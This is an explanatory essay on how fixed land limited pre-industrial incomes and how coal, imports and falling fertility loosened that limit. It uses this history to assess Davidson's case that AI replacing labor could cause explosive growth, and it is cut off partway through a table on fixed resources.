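# Fixed land in pre-industrial economies as a precedent and a limit for explosive growth from AI

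## How did fixed land hold down incomes before industry?

Before industry, output depended on land, which was in fixed supply, so population growth lowered output per person. Industry loosened that constraint, and growth rose. Could AI similarly loosen the constraint of scarce labor, and would land, energy or materials then limit growth?

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson made the fullest early case that growth could become explosive. He defines explosive growth as gross world product (the world's total output) growing by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. His case rests partly on the past 10,000 years, over which world output grew super-exponentially, meaning that its percentage growth rate rose. That rate passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after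 1900, though the ancient figures are very uncertain.

Davidson attributes much of this rise to accumulable inputs, meaning those whose supply grows with output. Machines are accumulable because a richer economy can build more of them. In a poor farming society people are accumulable too, because more food supports more people. This link ended with the demographic transition, when birth rates fell as countries grew richer, starting around 1880 in the leading economies. Land is a fixed factor, meaning its total supply does not rise with output.

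### Worse land and higher rents

In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), the English economist David Ricardo explained how rent rises when a growing population has a limited stock of good land. In his example, three grades of land yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn (a quarter is eight bushels) for the same outlay of labor and capital. While people are few, farmers work only the best grade and pay no rent, because there is enough for everyone. As the population grows, some farmers have to take up the second grade. Owners of first-grade land can then charge ten quarters in rent, because a farmer who pays it is left with 90 quarters, the same as on rent-free second-grade land. Once the third grade comes into use, rent rises to twenty quarters on the first grade and ten on the second.

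Rent also appears when farmers work the old fields harder. Ricardo imagined a tenant who gets 100 quarters from a first £1,000, 85 from a second and 75 from a third. Economists call this pattern diminishing returns, meaning that each added unit of one input raises output by less when the other inputs stay the same. The landlord can claim whatever each earlier outlay yields above the latest one, which comes to 15 quarters in total after the second outlay and 35 after the third.

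In this account, high rents result from scarcity. "A rent is paid because corn is high", Ricardo wrote. He argued that bread would be no cheaper if landlords gave up their rents, because the price of corn depends on the labor needed to grow it on the worst land in use.

Better farming methods ease the pressure on land for a while, so farmers abandon the worst land and rents fall. But cheaper food raises profits, and higher profits raise the demand for labor. Wages then go up, the population grows, and farmers eventually return to the land they had abandoned.

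### The population response

Thomas Malthus argued in his 1798 essay on population that higher wages lead to more people. When incomes rise above a certain level, more children survive and population grows. When incomes fall below it, two kinds of check bring population down. The introductory essay *The Malthusian Trap* lists famines, plagues and wars as "positive" checks, which raise deaths, and late marriage, celibacy and birth control as "preventive" checks, which lower births. In his second edition, Malthus allowed that this income level differed between countries, so "subsistence" need not mean the edge of starvation. In a Malthusian economy, higher income therefore raises population until income per person falls back to its old level.

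### Both ideas in one model

A single equation holds Ricardo's half of the story:

Y = A·L^α·W^(1−α)

Y is output, L is labor (here the same as population) and W is land, which never changes. A stands for technology. Economists measure it as total factor productivity, or output per unit of all inputs combined. Dividing by L gives income per person:

Y/L = A·(W/L)^(1−α)

So income per person depends on technology and on land per person. If markets are competitive, the exponent 1−α is also land's factor share, the fraction of total income that goes to landowners.

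*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) models Malthus's half of the argument just as simply. Parents spend a fixed fraction γ of their income y on children, and each child costs ρ, so each adult has γy/ρ surviving children. Population holds steady when that number equals one, which happens at y = ρ/γ. This income depends only on the cost of children and the share of income parents spend on them, so in the long run better technology or more land increases the population but not income per person.

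Take a land share of one third and set everything to 1 at the start.

| | Technology | Population | Income per person | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plague kills 40% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.19 | 0.71 |
| Population recovers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Technology doubles | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Population catches up | 2 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

After the plague, each survivor has 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as much land. The cube root of 1.67 is about 1.19, so income per person rises by about 19%. In the last row, land per person must fall to one eighth of its old amount to cancel a doubling of technology, because the cube root of one eighth is one half. Population therefore ends up eight times larger, and only landowners are better off. They still take a third of output, so they collect eight times the rent. The model takes technology as given, though Michael Kremer and others have argued that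 larger populations also produced more ideas.

### England after the Black Death

The plague of 1348 comes close to an experiment on this model, because it killed people without reducing the amount of land. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) compares the real wages of unskilled English building workers with England's population in each decade from 1250 to 1860. Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved the population and real wages rose substantially. Then population recovered and wages fell. By 1630, both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Technology could not have improved much in between, because the same number of people on the same land would then have earned more.

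Bouscasse and colleagues estimated how strongly wages responded to the fall in population by comparing the 1340s with the 1360s. They skipped the 1350s because a law of 1351, the Statute of Laborers, had capped wages at their pre-plague level. Each 1% fall in population went with a rise in wages of roughly 0.7%, assuming that the plague had a far larger effect than anything else that changed between those two decades.

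In the equation above, that 0.7 would be land's share of income, which is very high. But the equation assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and when it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. With an elasticity of 0.66, which Bouscasse and colleagues take from other research, the same wage response implies a land share of 0.46. Either way, English wages moved more than in the worked example. At the measured rate, a 40% loss of population would have raised them by about 43%.

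Incomes returned slowly to their long-run level. A doubling of real income added only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade to population growth, and half of a plague's effect on population remained more than a century later. A run of good harvests or inventions could therefore keep incomes above their long-run level for many generations.

### More people or richer people?

The model implies that countries with better land and better technology should have denser populations but hardly any higher incomes. Ashraf and Galor tested this for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They used the time since a country's inhabitants took up farming as a proxy for technology, reasoning that early farmers got a head start in writing, metalwork and cities. They measured land quality by the share of arable land and an index of soil and climate, and they controlled for latitude, access to water and differences between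 continents.

Across 31 countries with income estimates for 1500, a 1% longer history of farming went with 1.34% higher population density but only 0.16% higher income per person. Land that was 1% better went with 0.58% higher density and 0.04% higher income. Neither income effect differed significantly from zero.

Some other factor might have made certain regions both early to farm and densely populated later. To account for this, Ashraf and Galor used the number of wild plants and animals suitable for domestication in each region in prehistory, which could hardly have affected density in 1500 except through the start of farming. In the 96 countries with such data, the effect of early farming on density was even larger, at 2.08%. They had data for too few countries to do the same for income.

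The finding on income is less certain than the finding on density. With only 31 countries, the margin of error is wide, and the data are still compatible with an income effect of 0.4% for early farming. The income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. If he had built Malthusian assumptions into them, the test would be circular, but he denied doing so. When Ashraf and Galor gave more weight to countries with better data or larger populations, early farming had a weakly significant effect on income in the year 1000, of 0.12% to 0.14%, which is still small compared with the effect on density. The evidence that early farming affected density much more than income is much stronger than the evidence that it did not affect income at all.

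### Did incomes really stand still?

Historians who reconstruct national output find that income per head rose slowly. *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2015) adds up the output of English farming, industry and services from sources such as manorial accounts and probate inventories, and finds that GDP per head doubled between 1270 and 1700. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022) puts average growth at 0.18% a year. For Holland, *Persistent but not consistent* (van Zanden and van Leeuwen, 2012) finds growth of 0.19% a year from 1347 to 1807, enough to multiply income by about 2.4.

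Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, finds no sustained growth in the same figures. All of England's gains before 1750 came in two half-centuries, 1350–1400 and 1650–1700, and population fell in both. Dutch income per head rose by roughly 56% between the 1540s and the 1590s, while population also grew. Income per head then stalled, and in 1800–07 it was only 4.4% higher than two centuries earlier. Goldstone calls these episodes "efflorescences", bursts of invention and trade that raise incomes for a few decades, until the gains run out and population growth absorbs any later ones.

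Goldstone's reading is more Malthusian than Broadberry's, but it still departs from the strict Malthusian model. English population shrank by only 0.04% a year between the 1650s and 1700, while income per head grew by 0.82% a year. The slight increase in land per person cannot explain that growth, and Goldstone points to a boom in exports of light woollen cloth.

Van Zanden and Bolt (2021), in *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national accounts*, object that Goldstone picks out peaks and troughs from series full of error. Fitting a trend to all the Dutch data gives steady growth of about 0.2% a year with no significant break. The complaint about picking peaks is fair, but a trend line can also make one burst and a long plateau look like a gentle climb, so the regression is weaker evidence than they suggest. Perhaps more worrying for everyone, they also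 show that estimates of English growth depend on the method. Income per head rose by 150% between 1250 and 1820 if researchers add up output sector by sector, but by 50% if they infer it mainly from wages and the growth of towns.

The Malthusian reply starts from those wages. In *Malthus, Wages, and Preindustrial Growth*, Clark, Cummins and Smith (2012) argue that a day's pay bought as much in medieval Europe as in 1800, even in England, so there is no long rise to explain. Their evidence includes occupations in probate records, which indicate that only 60% of English workers were in farming in 1560–79 and again in 1653–60, a much smaller share than a country close to hunger would need.

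Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Clark's Malthus delusion*, answer that Clark assumes people worked the same number of days every year. This assumption seems to be the main point of dispute, and dropping it may reconcile much of the evidence. Broadberry's growth rates imply that England's population grew about 2.75-fold between the 1450s and the 1650s while income per head rose by 5%. With a land share of one third and unchanged technology, income per head should have fallen by 29%. Broadberry's breakdown of growth over roughly the same period attributes the difference to longer working years and more education, while total factor productivity fell by 0.19% a year. English families therefore kept up their yearly incomes partly by working more days at a lower daily wage, which counts as growth in the national accounts but is a poor escape from Malthusian limits.

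So a strict reading, in which income per person never rises for long, is probably too strong for England and Holland. But the rise was very slow. At 0.18% a year, income per person takes nearly four centuries to double, compared with thirty-five years at the 2% that Davidson gives for the leading economies since 1900.

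## How did industry loosen the hold of land?

For incomes to double every few decades, output had to stop depending so heavily on land. *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998; final version 2002) presents an influential model of how that could happen. The Solow of the title is Robert Solow, whose model of modern growth includes capital and labor but no land.

### Farms and factories

Their economy produces a single good in two ways. One resembles a family farm and uses land. The other resembles a factory and needs only capital and labor. With the values Hansen and Prescott chose for the exponents, the two production functions are:

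Farm: Y = A_farm · K^0.1 · L^0.6 · W^0.3

Factory: Y = A_factory · K^0.4 · L^0.6

K is capital, and L and W are labor and land, as before. The exponents are also factor shares, so workers earn 60% of income in both sectors. On farms, landowners get 30% and owners of capital get 10%, while in factories owners of capital get the remaining 40%. Hansen and Prescott had no good data on shares before 1800, so the farm numbers are largely assumptions.

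At first, only farms operate. Their productivity creeps up by 3.2% per 35-year generation, and population growth absorbs the gain. Factory productivity rises by 52% per generation, but it starts so low that nobody would build a factory. Firms do so only once

A_factory > (r/0.4)^0.4 · (w/0.6)^0.6

where w is the wage and r is the rental price of capital. The right-hand side is the cost of the cheapest mix of capital and labor that would yield one unit of output if factory productivity were 1. Suppose that this cost is 10 and that factory productivity starts at 1. After five generations it has reached 8.1, and a factory would still lose money. After six it has reached 12.2, and factories open.

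The switch is bound to come, because Malthusian population growth keeps wages and the price of capital constant while factory productivity keeps rising. Workers and capital then leave farming, and in Hansen and Prescott's simulation less than 1% of either remains after three generations. As farming shrinks, landowners' share of total income falls to 15% when farms produce half of all output, and then toward zero. Farming never stops completely, because land has no other use in the model and its rent can always fall far enough to make farming pay.

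Population growth no longer lowers output per person much, because factories can double their output by doubling capital and labor, and capital can be accumulated. As evidence, Hansen and Prescott cite the value of American farmland, which fell from 88% of a year's GDP in 1870 to 9% in 1990. They think the 1990 figure would have been below 5% without farm subsidies.

The weak point of Hansen and Prescott's model is its assumption that factory productivity grew by half in every generation, including those before factories existed. The model therefore explains why an economy abandons land-intensive production once it has a good alternative, but not where that alternative comes from. Hansen and Prescott also suggest that bad policy could hold factory productivity down for a long time, which might be why England industrialized before China.

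### What English rents imply

Bouscasse and colleagues looked for this change in English data. They compared wages with population to estimate a curve showing how far wages fall as the population grows. If workers earned more in a given decade than the curve predicts, productivity must have risen. To allow for capital, they added rates of return on land and on loans secured by property, as well as an index of land rents and estimates of the capital stock from 1760 onward.

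"When Did Growth Begin?" finds no productivity growth in England between 1250 and 1590. Growth began around 1600, averaged about 2% per decade until 1800, and rose to 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860. The starting date is uncertain. In the simplest version of the paper's model, there is a 59% chance that growth began before 1640.

England's population grew very fast after 1760, yet wages held up. Either productivity was rising quickly or land had become less important. Wages alone cannot separate these explanations, but rents can, because they would have risen in step with the country's total wage bill if land had kept the same exponent in the production function. Rents rose only modestly while labor and capital grew explosively. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore estimate that land's exponent fell from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 by 1860.

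This changes how much productivity growth they need to explain the data:

| Model | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labor only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, and land's exponent falling after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

*Productivity growth per decade, as estimated by Bouscasse and colleagues.*

Most of the apparent burst of productivity in the second row shows up in the third as a move away from land. Bouscasse and colleagues accept either label, since a simple model counts the move away from land as part of productivity and a more detailed one counts it separately.

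The evidence is stronger for the fall in land's exponent than for its starting level of 0.54. That figure comes from adjusting the 0.7 wage response to the Black Death for capital, and both numbers overstate landowners' share of income if land and labor were poor substitutes. The rents after 1760 are an index, so they are evidence only of the fall.

Bouscasse and colleagues credit the boom to both the move away from land and faster productivity growth, which still more than doubles after 1810 in their preferred estimates. Some later commentators have concluded that the move away from land would have produced the whole boom without any other rise in productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute land's declining importance mainly to coal-burning steam engines, but their equations contain no coal, so they do not measure its effect. They also assume that land's exponent was constant until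 1770, so any earlier move away from land would appear in their results as productivity growth.

### Coal in place of woodland

Industry had probably begun to loosen the hold of land earlier, by switching from plants to coal for energy. Before coal, almost all energy came from plants, as food for workers, fodder for draft animals or wood for fires, all of which took up land. The historian E. A. Wrigley argued in *The Path to Sustained Growth* that a yearly harvest of plants could never have supplied enough energy for railways or large-scale ironmaking. He calculated elsewhere that smelting 10,000 tons of iron with charcoal meant felling 100,000 acres of woodland.

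*Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2014) cites an estimate that England would have needed 11 million acres of woodland, about a third of its 32 million acres, to replace the energy in the coal it mined in 1800. England and Wales burned roughly four times as much coal in 1850 as in 1800. At the same yield, replacing that coal would have taken about 45 million acres of woodland, more than the whole of England.

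Iron made with charcoal faced the same limit. According to the Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal in the Industrial Revolution?*, British iron output reached 2.5 million tonnes a year by 1850. Woodland covering half of Britain could have supplied enough charcoal for at most 1.25 million tonnes.

Much of this substitution came before steam. According to Wrigley's figures, which Bouscasse and colleagues reprint, coal supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales in 1700, twelve years before Thomas Newcomen built his first steam engine. People burned it to heat homes, brew beer and make glass and bricks. Even in 1800, steam supplied only 35,000 of Britain's 170,000 horsepower. *England’s early energy transition to fossil fuels* argues that skeptics about coal look at too late a period and pay too much attention to the steam engine. If so, coal may have caused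 some of the productivity growth that Bouscasse and colleagues find after 1600.

Coal replaced almost all firewood, but it did not replace fodder in the same way. Energy from firewood fell by nearly 90% between 1800 and 1850, while energy from draft animals rose by almost half. Without coal, an economy of that size would have needed far more fodder.

### Land overseas

Coal could not replace the land needed for food and clothing. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that Britain eased this constraint by drawing on land in the Americas. It imported cotton, sugar and timber, and enslaved people grew much of the cotton and sugar. Cotton cloth replaced wool and linen, which would have needed British pasture and fields, and sugar supplied calories that British farms did not have to grow.

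Imports reduce the demand for English land, so they would have held rents down just as coal did. The modest rise in rents after 1760 therefore cannot show how much of the relief from scarce land came from coal and how much from imports. Imports also blur the estimates of productivity, because Bouscasse and colleagues' measure includes gains from trade and colonial exploitation.

Imports gave Britain the use of land that already existed and that others could have used, whereas coal added to the world's total supply of energy that didn't have to come from living plants. Pomeranz treated both as important. He also argued that Britain was lucky in the location of its coal, since China's deposits were in the north and northeast, far from its most dynamic regions on the southern coast.

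### Did growth follow coal?

Fernihough and O'Rourke tested whether cities near coal began to grow faster than others once coal-using technology spread. They collected the populations of 2,147 cities in Europe and nearby regions between 1300 and 1900 and measured each city's distance to the nearest of 124 major coalfields. They allowed for differences between countries in each period, and for the effects of coasts, rivers, climate and land suited to potatoes.

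Fernihough and O'Rourke found that being near coal made no clear difference to a city's growth before 1750, but that cities near coal grew faster afterwards. Because people might have opened mines where a city was already growing, they also used distance to rock from the Carboniferous period, which often contains coal and formed long before there were cities, and the result held. Outside the United Kingdom the effect appeared later, as one would expect if coal-using technology spread from Britain.

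"Coal and the European Industrial Revolution" concludes that coal-using technology accounts for about 60% of the growth of European cities between 1750 and 1900. This estimate is much less certain than the pattern behind it, that cities closer to coal grew more. The paper subtracts each city's estimated gain from coal and adds up what is left. It defines closeness as 10,000 divided by the distance in kilometers, so the calculation in effect moves every city 10,000 kilometers from the nearest coalfield. A number smaller than 10,000 would give a smaller percentage. Cities near coal may also have grown partly by attracting people and industry from elsewhere, which would not add to total growth.

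Several economic historians think Britain could have managed without coal. Gregory Clark and David Jacks estimated that replacing it with Baltic timber would have cost no more than 4% of GDP, even in the 1860s. Joel Mokyr argued that inventors would have turned to water, wind and peat, and that fuel was a small part of costs in most industries. Fernihough and O'Rourke mention the reply that cotton mills used ten pounds of coal for every pound of raw cotton, so fuel was a small expense only because coal was so cheap.

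The Baltic calculation seems sound for the early decades, when Britain used so little coal that foreign forests could have replaced it, but it is less convincing later. Baltic timber is also a product of land, and by the 1820s replacing British coal would already have taken a forest the size of Britain. Clark and Jacks accept that timber supplies would have come under strain by the 1860s, but they argue that the textile revolution would have been well under way before energy became a serious limit. So Britain could perhaps have started to industrialize without coal, but it is hard to see how it could have kept up the same pace.

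### Why population had to stop catching up

Even with coal and imported cotton, better technology could have simply supported more people at the old standard of living. England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, or about 10.4% per decade. In Bouscasse and colleagues' model, productivity must grow at land's exponent times the rate of population growth to keep wages level. With the old exponent of 0.54, that comes to 5.6% per decade, far more than the 2% England managed before 1800. The new exponent of 0.29 lowers the requirement to 3%, so productivity growth of 5% leaves room for wages to rise.

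This arithmetic helps explain why wages stagnated in the late eighteenth century even though productivity was growing. Friedrich Engels blamed capitalists for keeping the gains. Bouscasse and colleagues think rapid population growth is enough to explain the stagnation.

The demographic transition changed who benefited from growth. Figures that Hansen and Prescott take from Angus Maddison show the difference for the United Kingdom:

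| | 1780–1890 | 1890–1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | × 3.4 | × 1.5 |
| Output per hour of work | × 3.4 | × 6.5 |

In the earlier period, population and output per hour grew by the same factor. After birth rates fell, most of the growth went into output per hour. Some of that rise surely came from faster technical progress rather than lower fertility.

Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that wages could have risen a long way without any fall in births. In a version of their model that allows for changes in days worked, land's exponent had fallen to 0.22 by 1860. With that exponent and productivity growth of 6% per decade, wages would eventually have settled at 18 times the level they would reach with no productivity growth. With the preindustrial exponent of 0.49, they would have settled at only four times that level.

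But wages level off in this model because population growth catches up with productivity growth again. The population would then be growing by about 27% per decade, enough to go from 20 million to more than 200 million within a century. Less dependence on land could have made people much richer for a long time, but incomes could not have kept growing indefinitely while population responded to them as before.

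Hansen and Prescott build the demographic transition into their model from historical data. Population growth speeds up until living standards have doubled, then slows, and stops once living standards reach 18 times their original level. They do not explain this pattern, but they mention two possible causes. Parents may have chosen to have fewer children and invest more in each, or jobs outside the home may have drawn women into paid work. In either case, lower fertility was partly a result of industrial growth, so it is hard to treat as a rival explanation.

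A lasting fall in births could not have started that growth on its own either. In a Malthusian economy, it raises income per person to a higher level, but no further unless technology keeps improving. Coal was also not enough by itself. It had lain under England throughout the Middle Ages, but it could replace charcoal in ironmaking only after Abraham Darby learned to smelt with coke, a purified form of coal, in 1709. New ideas were therefore needed to make coal useful. Coal and imports from land overseas let production expand far beyond what British soil could support, and smaller families turned more of that expansion into higher incomes.

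## Could AI free growth from labor as industry freed it from land?

The smaller families that let incomes rise may also have stopped growth from speeding up. Davidson argues that until about 1880, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) illustrates this with a population that doubles with every 100 new ideas. The first 100 might take a small population 3,000 years, but as the population grows, another 100 might take 1,000 years and a later 100 only 300.

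Ideas matter so much here because any number of people can use the same one at once. Doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output, so doubling the stock of ideas as well more than doubles it. Growth can keep accelerating if workers, machines and ideas all increase with output and new ideas do not become harder to find too quickly.

Once richer parents began having fewer children, new ideas made people wealthier but no longer more numerous. Growth in the leading economies then stayed roughly constant instead of accelerating. To show how AI could restore the old loop, in which new ideas led to more people and more people led to more ideas, Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that do any job more cheaply than a person. People could invest part of output in building more robots, just as they now invest in machines. Labor could then grow with output again, with robots taking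 the place of the extra people.

His other main argument does not depend on ancient history. Suppose someone keeps making laptops and giving them to the workers who would benefit most. The first billion would raise output, but after ten billion there would be hardly anyone left to use more. If AI systems could do the work as well, this limit would disappear. In many growth models, the crucial condition is that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1, so that enough capital can make up for any shortage of workers.

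### The comparison with land

Davidson compares labor with land only in a footnote to this second argument. He writes that "the fixed supply of land may have bottlenecked growth in ancient times" and that the Industrial Revolution may have removed this bottleneck. His main text compares robots with the growing populations of the past, not with coal or factories.

Other writers have since developed the comparison further. AI could let firms produce without workers, much as coal and factories let England produce with less land. The change could also be larger. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that land's exponent in England's production function fell by only about half, whereas full automation would shift all of labor's share of income to capital. Davidson puts capital's share today at about 40%, which leaves most of the other 60% to labor.

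But there is little sign of this so far, as labor's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s. Labor also has far more varied uses than farmland, so replacing it takes many more substitutes. People may spend their growing incomes on services such as health care that still need workers, and the AI industry needs people to design chips, build data centers and generate electricity. AI would free growth from labor only if it came to make up most of the economy and its whole supply chain needed few workers. There seems to be no serious estimate of how much labor that supply chain uses now.

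The history of farming also suggests how automation could fail to speed up growth. Machines made food cheap, people spent their money on other things, and farming shrank as a share of the economy until further improvements in it hardly affected total output. A 2017 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applies this reasoning to the whole economy, where a single essential task that still needs people eventually holds back everything else. In Davidson's example, machines that make bread and cheese instantly are of limited use if someone still has to assemble each cheese sandwich by hand.

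He replies that growth could be explosive for a long time before such a task mattered much. If only carers were irreplaceable, for example, output of everything else could soar until care took up most of people's spending. And not every country would let its spending on automated goods shrink toward zero, since these would include weapons. He seems right about the timing, but in making this point he accepts that the boom might end.

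### How much land is too much?

Robots would still need land and natural resources, so the restored loop might run into the same limit as the old one. Kremer's 1993 model shows when a growing population can outrun fixed land. Output follows the earlier equation for land and labor, in which 1−α is land's share, and people produce new ideas:

Yearly improvement in A = δ·A^φ·L^λ

Here δ is a constant and λ is the return to research effort. The exponent φ describes how past ideas affect new ones, and it is negative if each discovery makes the next one harder. Kremer also assumes that the economy is Malthusian and that population adjusts at once. Growth then accelerates if

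λ > (1−α)(1−φ)

Davidson takes the difficulty of research from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated φ = −2.1 from twentieth-century American data, assuming λ = 1. With these values, land's share must be below about 32%.

The worked example of the Malthusian economy helps explain this threshold. With a land share of one third, doubling technology made the population eight times larger. But with φ at −2.1, technology that is twice as good needs 2^3.1, or about 8.6, times as many people to keep improving at the same percentage rate. Eight is slightly too few, so growth would slow. With a land share of 30%, the population would grow tenfold and growth would accelerate.

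Davidson considers the condition plausible, partly because Kremer treated one third as a high estimate of land's share. The English evidence is less favorable, because with the preindustrial exponent of 0.54, doubling technology supports only 3.6 times as many people. Growth could still have accelerated if ideas were easier to find in the past, and they may well have been. Charles Jones's 2001 model of the past 10,000 years fits best with φ at about 0.5. At that value, 1.4 times as many people would be enough.

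This affects one of Davidson's central claims, that growth stopped accelerating because birth rates fell, not because research became harder. With φ at −2.1, the claim holds only if land's share was already below 32% when birth rates fell. England's land exponent was 0.29 in 1860, just below that threshold, but one country's figures are weak evidence about the world as a whole.

### Automation with some land left over

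Davidson also adds a fixed factor, which could be land or natural resources, to models in which AI replaces workers. Suppose that this factor receives 10% of income and capital receives the rest. In the simplest case, technology improves machines at a steady rate of g per year, whatever happens to the economy:

Y = (A·K)^0.9 · W^0.1

In the long run, capital and output grow at the same rate, x. The equation then gives x = 0.9(g + x), so x = 9g. Growth is fast but does not accelerate. Doubling the number of machines raises output by only 87%, so investment alone cannot keep growth going.

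The size of the jump depends on the starting point. With a constant workforce and a capital share of 40%, output grows at two thirds of g before automation. If output grows 2% a year, g must be 3%, and full automation raises growth to 27%, a little short of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. If technology improves all inputs equally and not just machines, growth rises from 2% to only 12%.

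Growth can accelerate if AI also does the research. Capital then replaces people in the equation for new ideas, again with an exponent of 0.9:

Yearly improvement in A = A^φ · K^0.9 · W^0.1

Technology now raises the productivity of all inputs, so each 1% improvement eventually leads to 10% more capital, which amounts to 9% more research effort. With φ at −2, research effort needs to rise by only 3% to offset the greater difficulty of research and keep technology improving at the same rate, so growth accelerates. If the fixed factor's share is 25%, research effort rises by exactly 3%, so growth accelerates only below that share.

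| Fixed factor's share | Growth with steady technology (g = 3%) | Growth with automated research (φ = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% a year | Accelerates |
| 10% | 27% a year | Accelerates |
| 20% | 12% a year | Accelerates |
| 25% | 9% a year | Stays constant |
| 33% | 6% a year | Slows |

*Long-run growth after full automation, calculated from the two models.*

In this second model, growth can keep accelerating only if AI takes over both research and production. If AI did all the research but firms still needed people to make goods, each 1% improvement in technology would add only about 1% to capital, far too little to offset the growing difficulty of research. If AI made all the goods but people still did the research, any fixed factor would prevent lasting acceleration.

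The 25% limit also applies to human labor as long as people remain necessary, because higher output no longer increases the population. Labor and land together still receive about 60% of income, so by this measure the economy is far from the point where growth would accelerate. These models also make the generous assumption that the fixed factor's share stays constant however large the economy becomes.

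### Gradual acceleration or a single step?

Davidson's loop explains the past best if growth accelerated gradually over thousands of years. His colleague David Roodman's 2020 model is of this kind, fitted to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, and the median forecast for the start of explosive growth is 2043. But the model predicted growth of about 7% for 2020, roughly twice the recent rate. Davidson thinks its predictions are too high because it assumes that higher output still leads to more people.

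Hansen and Prescott's model represents the rival view, that growth rose in a single step. The researcher Ben Garfinkel proposes a slow step between 1500 and 1900, with roughly constant growth before it. Estimates of world output before 1500 are too uncertain to rule out either view.

Kremer found some evidence for gradual acceleration in five regions that lost contact with one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Ranking the regions by their population at the start gives the same order as ranking them by their technology in 1500, a match that had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance. But population may not be the reason, since Eurasia, for instance, also had more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia.

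Other evidence favors a step. Roodman's model repeatedly underpredicts how fast output grew in the nineteenth century. When Davidson refitted it using only data from before 1600, it still showed acceleration, but each doubling of output raised the growth rate by about 13% instead of 46%. The median date for explosive growth moved from 2043 to 2951. Garfinkel examined the preindustrial data at greater length and found very little sign of smooth acceleration. Productivity did not grow in England before 1590, which also fits a step better, although data from one country might not reveal slow acceleration across the whole world.

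Davidson concludes that the ideas loop was important but that major structural changes also took place around the Industrial Revolution. This is reasonable, though there is little evidence for the loop before 1600.

If growth accelerated gradually in the past, we could expect AI that replaced workers to make it accelerate again. If growth instead rose in a single step, there is less reason to expect this, as Davidson accepts, but he argues that anyone who believes in past steps needs a reason to rule out another. The economist Robin Hanson used the timing of earlier steps to predict a new one by 2100, after which the world economy would double every two weeks or faster. Two or three steps seem far too few to support such a forecast.

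The comparison with land fits the single-step view better than Davidson's main argument. In Hansen and Prescott's model, becoming less dependent on land moves the economy from slow to faster growth, but growth does not accelerate indefinitely. The closest equivalent for labor is the model with steady technology, in which growth jumps from 2% to 27% and stays there. Someone who doubts the ideas loop could therefore still expect AI to raise growth greatly, but would have less reason to expect the rate to keep rising.

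### Davidson's odds and the evidence since

Economists were far more skeptical than Davidson. In a 2018 survey that he cites, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. The survey included growth figures for only the twentieth century and had no questions about advanced AI.

In the main text of his report, Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at "more than 10%", which he intends as a minimum. His central estimate is around 25% in the shorter companion piece and about 30% in an appendix to the report, where he adds that on another day he might have chosen anything from 15% to 60%.

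The appendix shows how he reached the higher figure. He gave a 45% chance that by 2080 AI would be able to do any job a top worker can do remotely. If so, he thought it 80% likely that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth, and 75% likely that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it. These multiply to 27%, and he added a little for causes other than AI.

Davidson was cautious partly because no large part of the economy was growing anywhere near 30% a year. Manufacturing had already been growing much faster than the rest of the economy before the Industrial Revolution showed up in national output. The economist William Nordhaus looked for similar early signs in American data on productivity, wages and capital. Five of his seven tests showed no movement toward explosive growth, and the other two pointed to a date around 2100. Davidson took this as evidence against explosive growth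 within two decades, though he noted that the fast growth of machine learning might be an early sign.

This objection had become much weaker by late 2026. Revenue from AI data centers has been growing so fast that it would transform the whole economy if the trend continued until 2030. But AI accounts for a small part of total output, and many small industries have grown quickly without affecting the total much. A clear fall in labor's share of income would be stronger evidence that AI was replacing workers across the economy, but this has not yet appeared.

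The 45% chance of sufficiently capable AI by 2080 now looks low, given how quickly AI has advanced since 2021. Raising it to 90% without changing the rest of the calculation would double the result to 54%. Most of the remaining doubt would concern how such AI would affect growth. Davidson's 25% chance of an unforeseen bottleneck is weak evidence on this, because he had done very little research on that question.

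## Would land, energy or materials stop AI-driven growth?

Land, energy and raw materials are the most obvious inputs that could limit AI-driven growth. Davidson's models gave the fixed factor a constant share of income. But if machines can replace workers but cannot easily replace land or energy, that share may rise as machines multiply, and growth would then be slower than his models suggest.

### When scarce resources cap output

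The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and the fixed factor. If capital includes machines that can do every job, labor hardly matters for output, and a standard production function is:

Y = [0.95·K^ρ + 0.05·(E·W)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

W is the fixed factor, and E is how efficiently the economy uses it. The fixed factor receives 5% of income at the start, when all the variables equal 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^0.95·(E·W)^0.05.

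| Capital | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 10 | 6.9 (34%) | 8.9 (5%) | 9.3 (1.6%) |
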